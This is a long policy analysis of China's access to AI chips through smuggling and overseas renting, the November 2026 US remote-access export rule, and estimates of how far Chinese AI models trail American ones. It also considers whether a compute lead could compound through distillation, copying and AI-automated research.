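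The three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch adapted its dealer-based method from the same work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Is a million chips too many to smuggle?

Amodei doubted that smugglers could hide a $10 billion trade or move a million chips. He seems to have underestimated the trade's value. Epoch's median estimate is that 466,000 physical chips were smuggled by the end of 2025. The chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost a little over $30,000 each, so the trade would have been worth about $14 billion over two years. Investigators and journalists have found perhaps a third of it.

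He has probably been right so far about the number of chips, although the top of Epoch's range is 1.09 million. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of 280,000 chips a year, the total would reach a million around the end of 2027. Their combined computing power would pass a million H100e during 2026, because the chips are better than the H100.

It is unclear whether smugglers have kept up that rate. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Epoch thinks smuggling may have slowed because several large operations were disrupted. The sharp rise in black-market prices suggests that smugglers were not meeting demand.

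Smuggled chips are also hard to gather in one place. One dealer told The New York Times that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest order the newspaper described was for 2,000. A developer would have to combine hundreds of orders of the usual size to build a cluster of 100,000 chips. Renting gave developers an easier way to get a large cluster.

### Why renting was allowed

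US export controls apply when someone ships a chip to another country or transfers it within one, but a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia never takes possession of it. In October 2023, the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not mention renting, according to National Law Review (2026). Most companies took this to mean they could rent chips to Chinese customers.

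The department did little to correct them. In May 2025, it warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, both of which the rules already prohibited, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). But it also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including South-East Asia.

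Renting also reduced the incentive to smuggle. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's newest chips without paying black-market prices, and the data centre's owner could get support from Nvidia.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

About three quarters of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in South-East Asia, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Much of it is in Johor, which has relatively cheap electricity and connections to undersea cables. Alibaba's cloud business has three data centres there and three around Kuala Lumpur.

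The total is very uncertain because cloud companies do not publish their customer lists. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their computing power went to Chinese companies, and none would say. It reached its April 2026 estimate of about 1 million H100e by listing the large overseas projects it knew about, giving each a range of possible sizes, and adding an allowance for undiscovered projects. ByteDance's cluster in Johor, which Oracle runs, accounted for more of the uncertainty than any other project. ChinaTalk knew least about smaller cloud companies, many of which have had persistent requests from Chinese customers.

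ChinaTalk's April estimate was probably too high at the time. Its November estimate of 1.2 million H100e includes the roughly 700,000 that data centres in Johor and Batam added between January and October. If both numbers are right, Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100e at the start of the year, half the April estimate.

The Institute for Progress arrived at a similar total, estimating that rented chips would make up 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, or about 1.1 million H100e. It expected the share to rise to 31% by the end of 2027, which would be about 2.7 million of the 8.8 million H100e it forecast for China as a whole. The institute published these figures in October, before the United States restricted renting.

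Some of the disagreement is about what counts as renting. A Chinese company can rent a few chips by the hour, lease a whole data centre for years, or pay another company to buy chips and build a site for it. Megaspeed's contracts with Apex were of the last kind, and Alibaba's subsidiary paid large deposits before the hardware was in place. An estimate that includes planned sites or every chip a Chinese customer could rent will be much higher than one that counts only chips in use.

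### What rented chips can do

Rented chips abroad can do almost everything that chips in China can, probably including large-scale training. The chips in a training run must exchange data very quickly, but they can all be in the same building in Johor. Engineers in China only need to send instructions and training data and copy back the finished model. Long-distance delays would matter if a single run used chips in both China and Malaysia. In April, ChinaTalk thought these delays would probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, but by November it was counting them as suitable for training the most advanced models.

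Running trained models abroad is also practical. Sending data from China to Malaysia and back adds less than a tenth of a second to an answer that may take several seconds to generate.

Data rules are a bigger obstacle. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out that China limits the user data that companies can send abroad, so a developer may be unable to train on that data in Malaysia. The same rules make chips rented abroad better suited to serving foreign customers than Chinese customers. Chinese government agencies and armed forces would probably avoid rented chips for sensitive work, because a foreign company controls the hardware and could cut off access.

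### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The same limit covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

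National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold. S&P analyst Clifford Kurz said in Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* that this much computing power uses only about one megawatt of electricity, so the rule covers most data centres.

Chinese companies could not avoid the threshold just by spreading their chips over more sites, because the bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To rent 1.2 million H100e at 758 per site, Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 unconnected data centres. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

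A chip seller must also obtain the data centre's own checks on its users, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese users, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A licence is still necessary when a Chinese developer uses an intermediary, such as a Singapore company that rents the chips and trains a model on them for the developer.

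To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses the data centre. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still ship chips to its own site in Johor, but it needs a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

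Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could lose access to future chip exports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The 90-day period applies to sites that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the Bureau of Industry and Security has not defined.

Chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, are also exempt. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. ByteDance could use this exemption for TikTok.

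In its explanation of the rule, the bureau also wrote that the 2023 controls had always applied when a Chinese company was the real buyer of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the controls to report themselves. On this interpretation, a data centre built for one Chinese tenant needed a licence from the start. Courts may reject that interpretation because the government allowed the practice for three years, but the threat of enforcement could make some owners drop their Chinese tenants.

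### What could get round the rule

The clearest gap is in the United States, where the rule does not cover chips in data centres because they have not left the country. Chinese companies can still lease data centres there, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. They might struggle to find much space, because American developers already want more chips than they can get. The US government could also close this gap more easily than one abroad.

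The chips already in South-East Asia are a harder problem for the United States. Its main threat against a data centre is to withhold future chips, which matters to an owner who wants to expand. But an owner whose tenants are nearly all Chinese might prefer to keep those tenants and go without new American chips, since the existing chips would remain useful for several years. The bureau could respond by blacklisting the owner, and it has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

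Enforcement also depends on knowing what is happening inside foreign data centres. Chinese companies could hide behind owners in other countries, or train a language model on chips declared for video recommendations. Data-centre owners may know who is paying for the chips but not what the chips are running. Malaysia could help, since its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

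The Commerce Department could also weaken the rule by granting licences like those it gave for the H200. It will consider each application individually instead of refusing them by default.

### The first effects

In early December, the rule was less than three weeks old, and there were no reports of Chinese companies losing large numbers of chips because of it. It first affected future plans. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that investors in Johor had become more selective, and quotes Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, describing "a sudden chill amid a boom" there. Malaysia also told data-centre operators not to serve Megaspeed or the six related businesses on the US blacklist.

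American customers may take some of the capacity that Chinese companies had planned to use. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for data centres to stay strong but shift towards American cloud companies. If that happens, Chinese companies could struggle to return even if a later US government lets them rent again.

Renting has been one of China's most important sources of computing power in 2026. The table's estimates vary in quality, and the smuggling figure repeats Epoch's estimate for 2025.

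| Source | Added in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chinese factories | about 1.1 million |
| Rented in Johor and Batam, January to October | about 700,000 |
| Smuggled, if the 2025 rate continued | about 480,000 |
| Nvidia chips bought under US licences, to late October | 90,000 to 130,000 |

Beijing turned away most of the chips that the United States had licensed, so Chinese companies relied more on renting and smuggling. The United States is now trying to stop both.

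The rule will matter more in 2027. The Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow that year from about 1.1 million to 2.7 million H100e, an increase larger than Chinese factories are likely to add. If the United States holds rented capacity at its present level, China would end 2027 with about 7.2 million H100e instead of the 8.8 million the institute forecast. Even that total would require large numbers of foreign chips, either smuggled or sold under license.

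## Do fewer chips mean weaker AI models?

American companies own six to nine times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies own, rent and smuggle combined. Yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about two to eight months. A simple calculation suggests that a shortage this large should put a developer 10 to 19 months behind. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models. The measured gap also depends on which tests are used, because Chinese models do worse on unpublished ones.

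### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones by scoring a Chinese model on a set of tests and finding when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into its Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

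In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading US models. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high as V4 Pro's.

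In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on hacking skills alone. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

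The newest figures for the lag are the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag was 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot announced the model.

| Measurement | Chinese model | Lag |
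|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, partly unpublished tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI, hacking skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

Differences of two or three months between these figures mean little. A lag is shortest on the day a model comes out and then grows until the next release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. The frontier also moves in jumps, so an analyst must choose whether to compare a trailing model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the American models. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the first two choices lead to errors in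 opposite directions.

According to Epoch, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 index points behind closed ones since January 2026. But its figures also show that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points equal about seven months of progress, not four.

Raschka's comparison leaves out Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November, because Alibaba has not released the model's weights. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

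### What lag should a shortage cause?

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, a developer with 1/*R* of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g^t* = *R*. The expected lag is *t* = log *R* / log *g*. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the compute needed falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years.

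Amodei's figure was for cost, which also falls when hardware gets cheaper. The compute needed may fall more slowly, which would make the lag longer. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better methods alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage would mean a lag of 4.4 years, although he thought progress had since become much faster.

The formula also assumes that the follower's fleet stays the same size, but China's total compute has been roughly doubling each year. If the leader and the follower both double their compute each year while methods improve fourfold, the follower's effective compute grows eightfold, and the lag from a tenfold shortage drops to 1.1 years.

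| Shortage of compute | Lag if the compute needed falls fourfold a year | Lag if both sides also double their compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 16 months |
| 30 times | 29 months | 20 months |

Individual models also do better than the formula predicts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about one sixteenth of the training compute that Epoch estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 145 on Epoch's index, seven months after OpenAI's o4-mini reached that level, while the formula gives a lag of 16 to 24 months. Epoch marks its GPT-5 estimate as speculative, but the estimate would have to be several times too high to explain the discrepancy.

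More compute does not guarantee a better model either. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as K2 Thinking and scored only about two points higher.

A compute shortage of 2.5 to 4 times would cause an eight-month lag, and a three-month lag corresponds to a shortage of less than two times. If Chinese developers really have a tenth of the compute that US developers have, something is offsetting a factor of 2.5 to 7 of that shortage.

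### Is the real shortage smaller?

Smuggled and rented chips reduce China's shortage. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about ten times as much computing power as Chinese companies had bought legally or made in China. With smuggled and rented chips included, the gap was fivefold. In the formula, halving a shortage shortens the lag by four to six months.

National totals are also a poor guide to what each side spends on developing models, because American companies use many of their chips for other things. But the gap between some developers is larger when only research and development spending is compared. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and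 Zhipu spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Zhipu.

These are small companies, and ByteDance or Alibaba would probably compare better. Neither has published such figures.

### Copying methods

Developers use most of their research compute to find out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its research compute spending. The rest went to running experiments, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. A follower that could skip all of that other work would need about a tenth of the compute, which alone would offset a tenfold shortage.

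In practice, followers seem to save much less. Final training runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. If the two companies otherwise worked like OpenAI, MiniMax cut its spending by a factor of about 2.4 and Zhipu by about 1.3. MiniMax's saving is doubtful, because final runs account for about 12% of its spending if its video model is excluded.

Chinese developers also build on each other's work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people at Chinese laboratories said DeepSeek supplies everyone with a strong base model, which other companies then improve through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) likewise credits open publication with helping Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite their shortage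 of compute.

Copying takes time, however. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that learned a rival's method on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

Efficient engineering helps a follower catch up only if the leader doesn't use the same techniques. Moonshot says Kimi K3 turns extra compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. K3 contains 896 expert networks and uses only 16 at a time. American developers can study K3 and adopt what works, and they have more chips to test whether an idea still works in a larger model. Epoch notes that many of the most important advances,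 including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute.

### Distillation

Distillation probably does the most to offset the shortage. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It benefits from the research and training behind the stronger model without paying for most of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and says MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges.

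Epoch thinks those exchanges could have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens of training data. About 4 billion were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek R1's ability to smaller models. After training on R1's answers, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions, so a very small model cannot acquire all of R1's ability.

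Epoch concluded that distillation could reduce the compute needed "several-fold", but probably not tenfold. This fits fairly well with the factor of 2.5 to 7 that needs explaining, although Epoch calls its evidence patchy.

Distillation can't put a developer ahead, because it depends on a stronger model that already exists. American companies can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Developers that use distillation still have to do much of the trial-and-error training for reasoning themselves. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

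### Do benchmarks make the lag look too small?

Tests that developers can see in advance probably make Chinese models look better than they are. V4 Pro is about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind according to CAISI's evaluation. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

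CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and other researchers found a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The blogger gleech tested models on a new exam that was no harder for humans than the previous year's. Chinese models did 21% worse on the new exam and Western models 10% worse, though a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in 11.

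Kimi K3's results show how much the answer depends on the task. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its arrival as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

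Distillation could explain part of this unevenness. The public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a follower has few good answers to copy.

If the difference between public and private tests also applies to K3.1 Pro, its true lag in November was perhaps six months rather than two. That is still much shorter than one would expect from a tenfold shortage of chips.

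### Where a shortage shows first

AI developers use compute for final training runs, experiments and inference, and increasingly for AI agents that do research. The final run takes a small part of the compute budget, so a company short of chips can protect it and is more likely to serve fewer customers or test fewer ideas. The shortage can therefore become serious long before the company's best model looks weak.

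Moonshot shows signs of this. Access to K3 was unreliable in its first days, according to thezvi, and the company later looked for Blackwell chips in Europe to serve users. K3 also seems to need many tokens to reach its best scores, which makes each answer more expensive. Research agents would add to the demand on a small fleet of chips, because every agent is a running copy of a model.

Leaders of Chinese labs have been open about the problem. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He argued that benchmarks cover only public models, while American companies have many unreleased ones. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese companies a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an executive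 at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

Anthropic chose that quotation to argue for tighter controls, and Chinese executives may exaggerate a shortage to get more chips or government support. But Zhipu sells shares and models, so Tang had a commercial reason not to admit that the company was falling behind.

### Training on Chinese chips

China's own chips have so far helped more with inference than with training, where a crash or slow connection can hold up thousands of chips at once. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but later adapted V4 to run on them.

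Ascend chips can still help training indirectly, because using them to answer customers' requests can free Nvidia chips for experiments or training runs. Once a developer has moved all the inference it can to Ascends, it needs either more Nvidia chips or an Ascend system that can complete a large training run to expand training further.

### Will the lag grow?

One view is that the American advantage in chips will show up in models after a delay. New chips take months to install, and a training run takes months more. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026, so the models that benefit most should appear in 2027. Epoch thinks the gap in ability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has, and that both gaps could now grow. In the formula, doubling the American advantage adds four to six months to China's lag.

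Anthropic thinks the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months if it stops distillation and closes the gaps in its export controls. It also argues that extra compute allows experiments that produce better methods, so an advantage in chips compounds. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, but its argument is consistent with Epoch's evidence on where important advances have come from.

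Others expect copying and efficiency to keep the lag short. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their compute, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. On Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. UK AISI estimated the lag in hacking skills at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026.

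A shorter lag in months does not always mean a smaller gap in ability, because each month of lag covers more progress when the frontier advances faster. In Epoch's figures for open-weight models, both grew slightly, the lag from three months to four and the gap from about 7 points to 8. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects closed models to gain an advantage in learning directly from users' feedback.

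The evidence so far fits a roughly steady gap better than a closing or widening one. But it says little about 2027, because few of the models tested could have used the chips that American companies added in 2026. Several observations would help to decide between the two views:

- **Lag on unpublished tests.** If it passes 12 months during 2027, the delayed effect of chips is the better explanation. If it stays below eight while the American advantage in compute grows, copying and efficiency are.
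- **Time to match Mythos Preview.** UK AISI saw one of its largest jumps in hacking ability with this model and warned that its earlier lag might not apply. At that lag, an open-weight model would have caught up by about November 2026.
- **An end to easy distillation.** If American companies keep their best models private and the lag quickly grows, Chinese developers were depending mainly on copied outputs.
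- **The loss of rented chips.** The American rule on remote access starts to affect existing data centres in February 2027. Delayed Chinese releases after that would show how much those chips mattered.
- **A frontier model trained on Ascends.** This would mean that Huawei's output counts towards training as well as inference.

### Has powerful AI needed millions of chips?

No training run with a published estimate up to the end of 2025 needed close to a million chips. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a run uses 30% of that speed for 90 days, each chip contributes about 2.3 × 10^21 operations. Dividing Epoch's estimates of training compute by this number gives the number of H100s each model would have needed.

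| Model | Training compute (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6,500 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 29,000 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 220,000 |

A training run ten times as large as Grok 4's would need about 2 million H100s. American developers may have done one in 2026, but they have not published the figures.

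Amodei's claim holds up better when applied to all of a developer's chips. The American companies with the best models now probably have access to millions of H100e each, counting those used for experiments and inference. Their models outperform most people at a wide range of mathematical, scientific and programming work, though not yet at "almost all things". Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that robots succeeded at only about 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global (2026).

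The leaders have millions of chips, but a model as capable as theirs may not require that many. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's score within about two months, and Moonshot is very unlikely to have a million H100e. This doesn't prove that a small fleet is enough, since Moonshot could learn from American models that had taken far more compute to develop. Millions of chips may be necessary to reach a new level of ability first, while a follower can reach it soon afterwards with many fewer.

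The number of chips still limits how much a follower can use its model. A developer with a tenth as many chips as an American rival can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model, whether to answer customers or to do research.

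## What would follow if only the United States had the chips?

China already has the equivalent of several million H100s, so it is too late for only the United States to have the chips. American developers could still have far more than Chinese developers. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic may each have 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents (H100e), while even ByteDance probably has less than a million.

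Amodei thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. For that to happen, four claims have to be true:

- More chips give a developer better models and more copies of them.
- Those copies speed up AI research, so the lead grows.
- The lead brings military and economic power.
- Rivals cannot copy or steal the technology in time.

There is good evidence that more chips mean more copies, but much less that rivals would fail to catch up by imitation or theft.

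### Toy example 1: how many copies can each side run?

Suppose two developers have the same model, and each running copy needs 8 H100e. A developer with 5 million H100e can run 5,000,000 ÷ 8 = 625,000 copies at once, while one with 500,000 H100e can run 62,500.

Most of those copies would be serving customers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a leading developer would use 5% of its compute to run AI researchers. At that share, the two developers would have about 31,000 and 3,100 AI researchers.

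A copy of an AI can do more work than a person because it can work faster and never stops. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that 200,000 copies could do as much as 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level and takes about as much compute to run as it does now.

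In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei imagined something even larger appearing around 2027, a country of 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. At 8 H100e each, 50 million AI copies would need 400 million H100e, about eight times the world's total at the end of 2026. AI could match such a country around 2027 only if each copy did the work of many people or needed far less hardware.

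A tenth of the workforce would still be 62,500 expert-level AI copies. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, so that many copies would transform a Chinese laboratory. Greater resources have also given the United States only a modest lead in model quality so far. The Next Web (2026) reported that private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's, yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on Arena, which means users would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

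### Toy example 2: how fast would the gap grow?

If research speed grows as compute to the power 0.4, a country with ten times the compute does research about 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). While the leader makes 12 months of progress, the follower makes 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 months, so the gap widens by about seven months a year. This example assumes that each side has to discover its own methods, whereas the earlier formula for the lag assumed that both sides had the same ones.

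The 0.4 is a guess that Kokotajlo and Lifland based on informal polls. In one poll, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies uses more compute. If 60% is right, the gap widens by about five months a year.

New ideas may also get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this by making the rate of improvement proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A is the quality of existing algorithms, E is the compute for experiments, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.4, a follower with a tenth of the compute takes 2.5 times as long to reach a given level, whatever β is. The gap in months therefore stays the same if ideas get harder to find, but each month represents a smaller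 improvement.

Even if the follower copied nothing, the gap would eventually stop growing as long as both fleets kept expanding. If both grew 2.6-fold a year, roughly the recent rate for the world, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have as many as the leader had about 29 months earlier. It could repeat what the leader did with them, so the gap would level off at about 29 months.

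The gap stops growing sooner if the follower copies the leader. Suppose the follower uses published papers, new employees and distillation to close a tenth of the gap every month. If the leader's faster research adds 0.6 months to the gap each month, the gap stops growing at six months, when copying also removes 0.6 months each month.

| Share of the gap copied each month | Where the gap settles |
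|---|---|
| None | About 29 months, if both fleets keep growing |
| 5% | 12 months |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 20% | 3 months |

Observed lags are closer to the rows with copying. Without copying, a tenfold compute shortage would have added about 20 months to China's lag between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag over that period at seven months, which corresponds to copying about 9% of the gap each month. However, the shortage may have been less than tenfold.

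### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The second toy example assumes a constant research speed. If better AI speeds up research, a gap of the same number of months will represent more and more progress.

AI already does a large part of the work at leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Chan and colleagues cite newer Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

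Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents researched how to use a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

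The effect on the speed of research as a whole is harder to estimate. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in reporting fast progress, but Chan and colleagues report similar changes at OpenAI and Google.

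Whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI improves depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because better AI adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A seven-month lead at that speed would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate.

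A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see whether extra research labour could make up for limited compute. It could in their basic model, but not when they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. Epoch AI explains that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust that it will work on a large one.

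Other possible limits include a shortage of data, tasks that only humans can do, and the months that each large training run takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a developer may lack the compute to train a better model even after it finds better methods. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosive acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

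The United States would benefit from having more chips whether experiments are the bottleneck or AI labour can replace them. It could run more experiments in the first case and more AI researchers in the second, but a runaway lead is likely only in the second.

American companies might also choose to slow down. Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) forecast that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If Chinese companies did not also wait, the delay would use up part of the American lead.

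### Can rivals copy or steal the technology?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, expects ideas to keep spreading between the two countries. Its essay *Why America Wins* says companies learn by reading rivals' papers, using their models and hiring their staff. The group thinks this is why all the large developers are within about a year of each other.

A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would save even more time, because it could run the finished model without doing the research or training behind it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both weights and research secrets but never quite catches up.

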